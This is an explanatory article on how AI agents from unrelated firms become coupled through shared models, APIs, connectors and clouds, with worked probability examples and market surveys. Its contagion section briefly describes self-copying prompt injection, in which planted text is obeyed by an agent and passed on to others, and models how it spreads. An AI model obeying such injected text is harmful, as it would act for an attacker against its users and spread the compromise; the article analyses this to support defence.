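# Hidden coupling among AI agents through shared models, APIs and infrastructure

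## How separately built agents come to depend on the same things

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a database or an email account, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, process documents and place orders. Hardly any of these companies train their own language model. They rent one, and they rent or borrow most of the other parts, so two agents whose developers have never heard of each other may run on the same model, the same connecting software and the same data centre. Agents that share parts in this way are coupled, and the coupling is hidden when their developers do not see it or have not recorded it. Hidden coupling matters because agents that everyone counts as separate can fail together.

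### Two firms and what they share

A hypothetical case shows where the links can lie. A furniture retailer runs a customer-service agent bought from a software vendor, and a wholesaler of hospital food runs a purchasing agent written by its own engineers. The firms share no customers, owners or contracts. Each has a fallback provider, a second model or cloud service that its agent switches to when the first one fails. One day the retailer's agent stops replying to customers, and within the hour the wholesaler's agent starts approving orders at prices it should have refused. Staff at each firm find a fault at a supplier, fix what they can and close the ticket, without learning of the other firm's trouble.

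The two agents are most likely to share a base model, a large general-purpose model on which many separate products run. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover agents, puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 80 per cent of the market for such models, so two firms could easily pick the same provider by chance. If they share a model, a flaw in it or a change its owner makes affects both agents at once. Backup providers may not separate the firms either. If the retailer uses provider A with B in reserve, and the wholesaler uses B with A in reserve, both still depend on the same two suppliers.

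Neither firm holds a copy of its model, so the agents reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program call a model or service that someone else runs. Some developers add a routing gateway, a service that forwards each request to whichever model is available or cheapest. The gateway may also handle the switch to the fallback. If both firms use the same gateway and it goes down, they lose access to the main model and the fallback together, even though both models still work.

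Separately built agents can also depend on the same tool connectors, the software that lets an agent use an outside service such as email, files or a database. Many connectors follow one standard, the Model Context Protocol, and agents can choose them from public directories. Agents increasingly write them, too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, cites work from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of such tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. If the coding agents that write them run on the same few models, a mistake that one model makes repeatedly could appear in connectors that unrelated firms install.

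The layer below the connectors consists of software packages, ready-made code that developers download instead of writing their own. A faulty release reaches every product that updates to it. The next layer down is the cloud and its data centres. Trout and colleagues estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60 per cent of the cloud computing, storage and networking behind agents. If two model providers rent space from the same cloud company in the same region, a fallback model from one provider can run in the same building as the main model from the other.

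Agents can also depend on the same information, which a diagram of suppliers would not show. The wholesaler's agent reads a price feed that many other agents also read. If the feed is wrong, agents with nothing else in common will all act on the wrong price, even though each is working as its developer intended.

### Why the layers are so narrow

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a large population of agents will probably run on a small number of similar models, because only well-funded organisations can afford to train the leading ones. Agents that run on the same model inherit the same failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Even rival models could become alike, they add, because developers draw on overlapping training data and may come to train models on one another's output. However,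 they also note that new developers, including DeepSeek, had just produced cheaper models with state-of-the-art performance.

A monoculture is a population in which most members rely on the same or very similar models. The term was used for algorithms before agents arrived, and Hammond and colleagues cite work on it by Kleinberg and Raghavan from 2021. A few months after Hammond and colleagues' report, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, described what they called monoculture collapse, in which agents within one organisation that are supposed to check one another all fail on the same input. Their 2026 report applied the idea across company boundaries, where, they argued, nobody can verify how far the monoculture extends.

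Firms choose to share models, APIs and infrastructure because sharing lowers costs, gives a small firm a far better model than it could train, and lets one fix reach everyone. Trout and colleagues think insurers underrate that last benefit. Suppliers rebuild large parts of the technology every few months, they argue, so a hidden weakness has less time to do damage than it would in a slower industry.

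### Three ways for a shock to spread

In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because something they all depend on fails, not because one affects another. If a cloud region loses power, for example, the retailer's agent and the wholesaler's agent both stop. The common cause can also be a shared blind spot, in which case the agents keep running but make the same mistake. The Gradient Institute's 2025 report describes a hypothetical fraud-detection system with five specialised agents, all adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of language that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

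Contagion occurs when a failure or compromise passes from one agent to the next. It requires a channel between them, but not an attacker. In another hypothetical case from the 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000 on a bar chart. A procurement agent orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory around them, and a logistics agent books lorries and warehouse space in three states. Only the forecasting agent misread anything. All four agents belong to one manufacturer, but such errors could also spread between companies through the orders and invoices they exchange every day.

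Contagion can also be deliberate. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats that text as instructions. A self-copying prompt injection also leads the agent to pass the text on to other agents, which researchers have demonstrated in the laboratory.

Feedback arises when agents react alike and their combined reaction changes the conditions they all face. The usual precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The crash predates language models, but Hammond and colleagues suggest that such synchronised reactions could grow much stronger if a handful of models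 made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents.

The two invented firms could also face a simpler kind of feedback. Suppose a large model provider fails and thousands of agents switch to their fallbacks within seconds. If most of them have the same fallback, the surge overloads it and the second provider goes down too, even though each developer's choice was sensible on its own. Reid and colleagues include this kind of synchronised switching in their 2026 list of failures, along with runs and mass withdrawals.

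These paths can combine. Trout and colleagues class both self-copying prompt injections and flaws in near-universal protocols as weaknesses common to the whole technology. This makes sense because an injected text that works on one agent will spread further if the next agent runs on the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) still separates common exposure from contagion in a group of agents on one model. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A second supplier protects a firm from the first supplier's outage, but a filter between organisations would do more against an injected text that works on both suppliers' models. Using a second supplier may even add to the load in a surge, for which Trout and colleagues propose automatic halts like those on stock exchanges.

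The paths probably don't matter equally at present. When the Gradient Institute consulted firms for the 2026 report, it found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and none were doing so across several business functions through explicit protocols. Agents mostly interacted by accident, through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Contagion therefore has few channels to spread through, but common-cause failure can still occur because it doesn't require agents to be connected.

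### Why no developer sees the coupling

To find out what its agent has in common with other firms' agents, the retailer would have to ask the vendor which model and gateway the agent uses, then ask the gateway's operator where its servers are, and so on down the chain. It may not know that there is anything to ask about, since large software suites now routinely include agents and a firm can buy one without any technical staff. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, follow this chain from the developer of a model, through one or more firms that adapt it, to the business that uses it, and conclude that no single actor has a complete picture. They think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that suppliers do not share what they know about risks. Sometimes the supplier does not know about a risk, and some risks arise only when the parts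 work together.

A firm that managed to trace its own chain of dependencies would still not see which of them it shares with other firms. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe shared reliance on common models in open environments as "unobservable to any deployer", because nobody there can compel disclosure. Market-wide data are also limited. Trout and colleagues, who quote the 80 per cent figure for model providers, note that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of deployed agents rely on those three providers, on the same two or three clouds, or on the same tools and data sources. Model market share is a reasonable proxy for the first of these, but it does not show which agents share which dependencies.

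Even a complete list of suppliers would not show whether agents are independent, because models from different suppliers may behave similarly. Reid and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that models from separate companies often have similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company. It is unclear whether this holds outside finance. If it does, a developer could carefully diversify its suppliers and still end up with agents that behave much alike.

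Testing does not close this gap, because developers test one product at a time. Hammond and colleagues (2025) criticized developers of AI systems in general for building and testing them in isolation even though the systems will interact in use. The wholesaler can cut off its main model during a quiet period and confirm that its agent switches to the fallback, but it cannot reproduce what happens when everyone else's agents switch at the same time. That would take a joint exercise among companies, which Hammond and colleagues expect commercial sensitivity to hinder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise holds that failures which compound across many deployments call for measures that no party can put in place alone.

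Monoculture can also make a failure harder to notice. Agreement among reviewers is reassuring when they are independent, but *Scaling Sameness*, a short explainer on monoculture from the Gradient Institute, points out that agents with the same training heritage may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way, and that an overseer cannot tell this from success. Suppose the wholesaler's agent accepts a price, the seller's agent confirms it and an auditor's agent approves the invoice. If all three agents run on one base model, and that model misreads the currency, the approvals from three companies amount to something closer to one check than three. The explainer recommends treating unanimity on an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a warning.

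Much of this is inferred from how these systems are built, and few harms have been recorded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the empirical evidence for correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems as limited, but says the risk may grow as such systems spread. Trout and colleagues report that attacks on weaknesses common to all agents have so far been demonstrations, with no major loss. They also argue that trouble at one model provider should stay contained, because each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup ready with a different provider.

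The backups are the most doubtful part of the optimistic case. They work well in a simple outage, but less well if they sit behind the same gateway or in the same cloud region as the first supplier, or if all the failed provider's other customers switch to them at the same moment. They may not help at all if both suppliers share a blind spot. A second supplier's value depends on how independent its failures are from the first's, which neither the retailer nor the wholesaler can measure from its own records.

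## What probability theory says about shared failure

If we know the dependence between two suppliers, we can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much the second one helps. A small amount of sharing can remove most of that benefit. The same reasoning applies to a second agent that checks the first one's work. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Two providers and one data centre

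Suppose the retailer's agent runs on provider A with provider B in reserve, and each provider is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, B is down for 1 per cent of the time that A is down, so both are down at once for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or about 53 minutes.

If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a data centre they both use, each is still down for 88 hours in total, so their published reliability figures do not change. But the data centre takes both of them down together for about 8.8 hours. The rest of their downtime overlaps by chance for about 43 minutes, which brings the total overlap to about 9.5 hours, nearly eleven times as much as before. Safety engineers use this calculation for backup equipment in power stations and call it the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause. Even a beta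 of 1% would nearly double the original overlap, to 1 hour and 44 minutes.

Adding a third provider helps little if it depends on the same data centre as the other two, because the retailer still loses about 8.8 hours a year. If the third provider doesn't depend on that data centre, the loss falls below six minutes. Three fully independent providers would all be down together for about 32 seconds a year.

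### Why averaging stops helping

Agents can also be wrong by varying amounts, as when they estimate a price. Suppose N agents estimate the same price and someone averages their answers. Each agent's error has variance s², the average squared distance of the error from its mean. Every pair of errors has correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

To get the variance of the mean, add up one term for every ordered pair of agents, counting each agent paired with itself, and divide by N². There are N terms for the agents' own variances, each equal to s², and N(N − 1) terms for pairs of different agents, each equal to r·s². Therefore:

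variance of the mean = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

If the errors of N agents each have variance s² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their mean error is s²(r + (1 − r)/N). As N grows, this approaches r·s². With s² = 100 and r = 0.4, the variance is 100 for one agent, 46.7 for the mean of nine and 40.6 for the mean of a hundred, and it never falls below 40. If the errors were independent, averaging a hundred agents would reduce the variance to 1.

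Investors know this floor as the limit to diversification. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* applies it to trading agents and identifies two sources of shared behaviour. Agents from one model family, meaning related models from one company, behave alike partly because of their common design and training. All agents also share some behaviour because they face the same conditions or read the same information. Suppose that, out of 100 units of variance, 60 belong to the individual agent, 30 to its model family and 10 to the whole population. A large group from one family then has a floor of 40. Spreading the group evenly over three families lowers the floor to 20, and adding more families cannot take it below 10. If the shared part came entirely from a faulty price feed, changing models would not lower the floor at all.

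Voting has a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives it for true-or-false questions. The paper assumes that a model's errors depend partly on a difficulty shared by all the models and partly on chance that is independent for each model. A large enough vote averages out the independent part, but the majority is still wrong on questions where the shared difficulty makes each model more likely to be wrong than right. If each model is right 80 per cent of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.4, the paper's formula leaves an error rate of about 9 per cent however many models vote.

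### How many independent agents a group is worth

The floor is easier to grasp as a head count. The mean of n independent agents has variance s²/n. Setting this equal to the variance of a correlated group gives the effective number, which is how many fully independent agents would give the same protection against error:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine agents with r = 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent agents. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no group counts as more than 2.5 independent agents.

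| Agents in the group | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The table suggests that a developer who already has several similar agents should look for a less similar one before adding more of the same. The example is plausible. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys, to nine real models acting as judges and got about 2.2 effective votes.

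However, the formula assumes that all the agents are equally accurate and equally correlated. If one is much more accurate than the others, averaging can be worse than using that one alone.

### When a compromise spreads

Contagion is calculated differently, using the average number of new cases each case causes, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* lists three factors that determine this number for a virus: the rate of contacts, the chance of infection at each contact and how long a case stays infectious. Multiplying them gives the reproduction number.

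Suppose a compromised agent sends messages to 10 other agents a day, each message has a 5 per cent chance of compromising its reader, and staff take three days to notice and clean up. The reproduction number is 10 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.5. New cases grow by half each round, so one initial case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round. If staff clean up within a day, the number is 0.5, and one case leads to only one more on average before the spread dies out. A developer can bring the number below the threshold of 1 by reducing any of the three factors enough.

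In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, derive the same threshold for a large group of randomly linked agents. At a reproduction number of 1.5, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58 per cent of the group. Dividing the group into four sealed segments limits an outbreak that starts in one place to a quarter of that. But they add that an attacker who starts an outbreak in every segment at once can still reach about 58 per cent of the whole group.

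Resistant agents lower the reproduction number because contacts with them cause no new infections. If a share p of the population is resistant, a reproduction number of R falls to R(1 − p), so the spread dies out once p exceeds 1 − 1/R. For R = 1.5, more than a third of the agents must be resistant, and for R = 4, more than three-quarters. To account for imperfect protection, *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission* divides the threshold by the vaccine's effectiveness, and the same calculation works for a filter. At R = 4, a filter that stops 80 per cent of attempts has to protect about 94 per cent of agents, and one that stops less than 75 per cent cannot end the spread even if every agent has it.

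These thresholds assume that every agent is equally likely to contact any other. In practice, a few agents may handle messages for thousands of others, and injected text that reaches those few can keep spreading even if the average agent has few contacts.

They also assume that resistance varies from agent to agent, but in a monoculture it may hardly vary. Suppose R is 3 when no agent is resistant, and an injected text works on exactly one of four models. If the population is split evenly among the four models, three-quarters of the agents resist the text, R falls to 0.75 and the spread dies out. If all the agents run on one model, there is a three in four chance that every agent is resistant and a one in four chance that none is. The average share of vulnerable agents is a quarter in both cases, but only the monoculture can have a large outbreak.

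Diversity is not always better in this comparison. If R were initially 5, the mixed population would have an R of 1.25, so the text would spread every time, though only among the quarter of agents it works on. The calculation also assumes that a text that works on one model fails on the others, which needs to be tested by experiment. Real agents on the same model also differ in their filters and permissions, so "all or none" is only a tendency.

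### A better shared algorithm can leave its users worse off

In each of these examples, a provider fails, an agent errs or an attacker gets in. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that sharing a tool can do harm even when everything works and the tool is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A candidate is worth the same to either firm and accepts any offer.

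If both firms use the algorithm, whichever chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would usually have got that evaluator's first choice. The proof makes this argument rigorous by assuming two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the person ranked first in either one is still better on average than the person ranked second in it. The other is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person.

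If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because the evaluator's judgments are independent of the rival's. If the algorithm improves enough, the firm does equally well with either. At that point, two firms sharing the algorithm do no better than a firm that uses its own evaluator against a rival with the algorithm. But that firm would do better if its rival also used a human evaluator, because it would face weaker competition. Both firms would therefore gain by going back to human evaluators. If the algorithm then improves very slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if it had never existed.

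The theorem guarantees that this happens at some level of accuracy above the human one, not at every level. An algorithm that is far better than the evaluators helps both firms. The two conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order, but they can fail in other models. In the Plackett-Luce model, which is also standard, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

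The losses in their examples are mostly small. In one, sharing reduces the total value of the people hired by about 4 per cent. In another, three firms each get 0.551 instead of 0.552. They note that such losses would be hard to notice because no shock draws attention to them. They also construct cases where sharing turns the total value from positive to negative.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied how large the loss from monoculture can be. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 theorem is Jon Kleinberg's.) They assume that no candidate has negative value, and that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places the others. Firms that each follow their own interest then get at least half the best possible total, for any number of firms and algorithms. Without the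 assumption about order, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Bias in the rankings weakens the guarantee gradually. If the right order can be as little as half as likely as the wrong one, the guaranteed share falls from a half to a fifth. Kleinberg and colleagues give the biases of language models as a reason for studying this case.

The theorem is most relevant to AI agents that compete for the same scarce resources. If the wholesaler's agent and its rivals all rank suppliers with one model, they will all go after the same cheap stock, and most will have to settle for suppliers the model ranks lower. The theorem does not apply to customer-service agents at unrelated firms, because they don't compete with one another for anything.

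### Where the formulas mislead

The effective number depends only on the average correlation between pairs, so it does not determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of all questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so the correlation between any two is zero. If the agents are fully independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But the same figures fit a case where all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on each of the rest. They also fit a case where no agent is wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on each of the rest. The chance that all three are wrong could therefore be 12.5, 25 or 0 per cent, even though every pairwise statistic is the same.

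Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point for any group of three or more, and uses a simple model to show why it matters. In the model, every agent gets the same few questions wrong, and the agents' errors on all other questions are independent. If those shared failures make up 1 per cent of questions and each agent is wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, the correlation between any two agents is only about 0.09, and ten agents have an effective number of 5.5. Five or six independent agents with that error rate would all be wrong about once in 300,000 questions, but these ten are all wrong at least once in 100. Like the shared data centre in the outage example, the hard questions add little to each agent's failures but account for nearly all the joint failures.

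Chen also disagrees here with Turkmen and colleagues, who assume that shared difficulty varies smoothly. If so, the chance that every model fails shrinks towards zero as the group grows, whereas a single shared flaw would keep that chance from falling below a certain level. Chen's measurements favour the shared flaw. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed together about 2.5 times as often as predicted by a smooth statistical model fitted to their correlations. This result rests on just 17 problems.

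Insurers of agents and supervisors of the firms that use them care more about such rare cases than about the average. Nagaraj and Lee therefore use the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a shared fault strikes 1 per cent of the time and costs each firm 100, while independent errors cost each firm 1 on average. The expected loss per firm is 2, but in a very large group the average loss per firm in the worst 5 per cent of cases is 21, and adding more firms does not reduce it. Without the shared fault, that average would be 1.

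Correlations also change, and they tend to rise when something has already failed. Provider B may be down 1 per cent of the time over the year but 10 per cent of the time when A is down, because A's customers have all switched to it. Both are then down together for 8.8 hours a year, almost as long as with the shared data centre, even though they share no equipment. Nobody could detect this risk from B's record on days when A was working.

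Agents that copy one another can produce the same effect. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent's harm depends partly on the average harm the others are doing. If agents pass on a fifth of that average, the total is 1.25 times what it would be without copying, rising to 2.5 times if they pass on three-fifths. A constant tendency to copy raises the average harm but, in a large group, adds no risk of its own. But if agents copy more under stress, the harm doubles everywhere at once, even when they have no model or supplier in common. Separating the agents into groups that don't react to one another reduces this risk, as long as the groups don't all come under stress together. It is unknown whether real agents behave like this, and Nagaraj and Lee leave fitting their model to actual deployments as an open problem.

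A high correlation between agents' answers can also overstate their risk of failing together, because the r in these formulas measures whether their errors coincide. Two independent agents that are each right 95 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions will agree on about 90 per cent of them, because both are usually right. Agreement is desirable when the shared answer is correct. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* simulated a market in which similar agents pulled prices towards their true value when the agents' information was accurate, and away from it when they all read the same false commentary.

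Sharing a reliable part can likewise be better than having two unreliable ones. A single provider that is down 0.01 per cent of the time leaves the retailer without service for 53 minutes a year, the same as two independent providers that are each down 1 per cent of the time. If the retailer and the wholesaler each have only one provider, choosing the same one adds no downtime for either firm, but it makes their outages coincide. That matters if one firm would have covered for the other, or if someone else, such as an insurer or a hospital that buys from both, has to bear both failures at once.

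## Surveys of what agents are built on

Applying these formulas to real agents requires knowing how many firms depend on the same supplier. The available evidence consists of an index of well-known agents, several surveys of corporate buyers, traffic figures from one routing gateway, and studies of how freely available models derive from one another. Most of it points to the same few companies, but each source measures something different.

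### Thirty agents and their models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed inventory, describing 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers screened 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that anyone could obtain, could do most of a task unaided, and were either popular or made by a prominent company. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents. They ran no experiments, so an agent counts as relying on a model if its developer's published material indicates that it does.

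By this measure, nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, the model families of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The exceptions are mostly Chinese, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. But many of the 30 agents provide little evidence about coupling between unrelated companies, because the AI Agent Index lists ten from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google themselves and five from Chinese companies, which run their own models. The other 15 come from 14 companies, including Salesforce, SAP and Zapier.

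But each of those 15 can have many businesses relying on it. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets its customers build agents with a product called Breeze. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically, so every firm that builds an agent with it depends on OpenAI.

Developers disclose much less about safety and about how agents interact with other systems. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, most often in these two areas. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the draft entries, but the companies commented substantively on only four of the 30. None of the 45 fields in each entry records which cloud or gateway an agent uses.

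Staufer and colleagues also see an advantage in concentration, which is that evaluators can put their effort into understanding a handful of models.

### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Trout and colleagues cite two sources for their estimate that three providers hold about 80 per cent of the market. One is the index of 30 agents, which contains no market shares. The other is *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, which puts the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 88 per cent.

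Between 7 and 25 November 2025, Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies. Respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and, where possible, compared the results with published financial figures. The result is an estimate of spending, so one expensive system can count for more than many cheap ones, though Trout and colleagues once describe it as a share of deployments.

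The figure isn't a share of agents either, because in the same survey only 16 per cent of deployments at large companies and 27 per cent at start-ups were agents, meaning that a model plans, acts and adapts to the results. Most of the rest followed a fixed sequence of steps. Companies had also bought 76 per cent of their AI applications instead of building them, and a buyer may not know which model an application uses. The figures are also becoming dated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts spending at $177 billion, more than four times the whole market a year earlier.

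Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which came first in Menlo's survey. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) put OpenAI first in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. They surveyed a non-random sample of 100 senior executives at very large companies and left out start-ups. They estimate OpenAI's share of these companies' spending on models at about 56 per cent, roughly twice Menlo's figure. Both firms disclose their investments, and the different samples may explain much of the gap.

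A third survey, Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026), covered agents directly. It recorded the main platform each of 162 companies used to coordinate its agents in August 2026. The table compares these results with an earlier estimate from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025).

| Source and date | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
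|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Share of business use of models | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Estimated share of business spending on models | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Large firms using the company's models in live products | 78% | 44% | – |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Firms whose main agent platform comes from the company | 33% | 11% | 24% |

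The order of the three companies depends on the survey question. Their combined share is lowest in the August survey, at 68 per cent, but that survey asked about platforms rather than models, and a firm can coordinate its agents with one company's software while calling another company's model. Better data were hard to get. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was disclosing financial figures in August 2026, so analysts relied on substitutes such as records from a company that issues corporate credit cards.

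Two firms would have about a 28 per cent chance of using the same one of the three providers, which have a combined share of 88 per cent in Menlo's November survey. This assumes that each firm uses one provider and picks it with a probability equal to that provider's share, so the chance is 0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21². The furniture retailer and the food wholesaler would probably have different providers, but an insurer with a thousand such clients would have about 400 of them on Anthropic's models.

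### Firms that use several models

Many firms use more than one provider. Wang and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the companies they surveyed used at least three model families, up from 68 per cent less than a year before. This is the best evidence in these surveys against a simple monoculture, but it is weak evidence about whether any particular agent could keep working during an outage. The figure includes models that companies are only testing, and it describes whole companies, which often choose different models for different jobs.

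An agent that uses one model to plan, another to write code and a third to answer customers needs all three. If each is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, some part of the agent is down almost 3 per cent of the time. Using several models protects the agent from outages only if one model can take over another's work. Trout and colleagues give no source for their claim that most developers keep such a backup. In the index of 30 agents, nine products, all for businesses, let the customer choose among providers, which is useful but is not the same as switching automatically when one fails.

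Using more models can also increase the overlap between firms. If there are five model families worth using and two firms each use three, they must have at least one in common.

Newer suppliers win customers, at least among developers who can switch easily. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports traffic through a large routing gateway, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. In the first week of December 2025, the most used model was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, with 12 per cent of tokens. Tully and colleagues treat the gateway as a guide to what start-ups and independent developers use, so Grok's share doesn't contradict their figures for larger companies.

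Agents now account for most of that traffic. Accounts that OpenRouter classes as agentic sent 19 per cent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 per cent by November 2026, while weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion. The gateway makes it easier for developers to spread their work over many models, but developers who use it all depend on the same gateway.

Meta is also challenging the three leaders. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes Meta's Muse Wonder as the company's first model to match theirs, but notes that Meta has neither a cloud business nor a sales force to sell it to companies. Three days after releasing Muse Wonder, Meta published Muse Spark Open, a model that anyone can download.

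### Family trees of open-weight models

Muse Spark Open is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A firm can run its own copy, which keeps working if the developer has an outage and changes only if the firm changes it. Tully and colleagues put the open-weight share of the business market at 11 per cent in late 2025, down from 19 per cent a year earlier.

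However, a private copy still has the original's flaws, and its origin may not be obvious. Tully and colleagues report that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for features its customers use, and that the coding company Cursor built its internal model on Qwen. An inventory that listed Cursor's model under Cursor's name would show the two companies using models from different suppliers, even though both depend on Qwen.

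Researchers trace such ancestry with family trees. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), the root of a tree is a model that was not adapted from another. Every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights a developer fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) used 143 models descended from one version of Qwen. The links were unevenly spread, and a version trained to follow instructions had the most. Some of the 143 were mergers, which combine the weights of several parents and so don't fit a tree that allows only one parent per model.

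*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) sampled more than 450 models from many families on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It counted one model as the parent of another only if the uploader had declared the relationship. In this sample, 14 models were derived from Google's Gemma 2B, 12 from OpenAI's GPT-2 and seven from a small Qwen model.

Both papers chose their models for experiments, so the counts show that many models can descend from one parent, but not what share of all open-weight models do. The counts also miss models whose developers don't name a parent. Even a complete count of descendants would be a poor guide to which models agents use. GPT-2, for example, dates from 2019 and is far too weak to run a modern agent, however many descendants it has.

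Researchers also disagree about what makes a model a descendant. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it was made by training, compressing or merging another model's weights, so sharing a design is not enough. The declared parents in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* also include cases of distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs and need not inherit any weights. The broader definition may be better for studying hidden coupling if a model can pick up another's mistakes by imitating it, which experiments on the models themselves would have to test.

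### Clouds and connectors

The evidence for the lower layers is weaker. Trout and colleagues took their 60 per cent figure for the three largest cloud companies from a Statista chart of the worldwide cloud market, which includes websites, company databases and many other uses unrelated to AI. These companies' share of the cloud services used by agents could be higher or lower.

The best count for connectors again comes from the index of 30 agents, in which Staufer and colleagues found that 20 support the Model Context Protocol. Twelve of the 13 products for businesses support it, compared with eight of the other 17. Only six agents, all for businesses, support Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents communicate with one another. This fits the Gradient Institute's finding that few firms were deliberately connecting their agents.

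Two agents that support the same protocol may share no connectors, and the researchers note that companies often promote their own connectors over open ones. The count is therefore a rough guide to how many products a flaw in the protocol itself could reach, but not to how many a fault in one popular email or database connector would affect.

None of these surveys cover the suppliers' own suppliers. Contracts for computing capacity are mostly private, although some become public, such as the lease of a Memphis data centre to a rival AI company. Official registers of critical suppliers may eventually record some of these links.

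Market share does not show whether different providers' models are likely to fail together. On Menlo's figures, a fault confined to one provider's models would affect at most 40 per cent of business spending, but one shared by the three leading providers' models would affect 88 per cent. The market shares are the same in both cases, so only tests of the models can show whether they share a fault.

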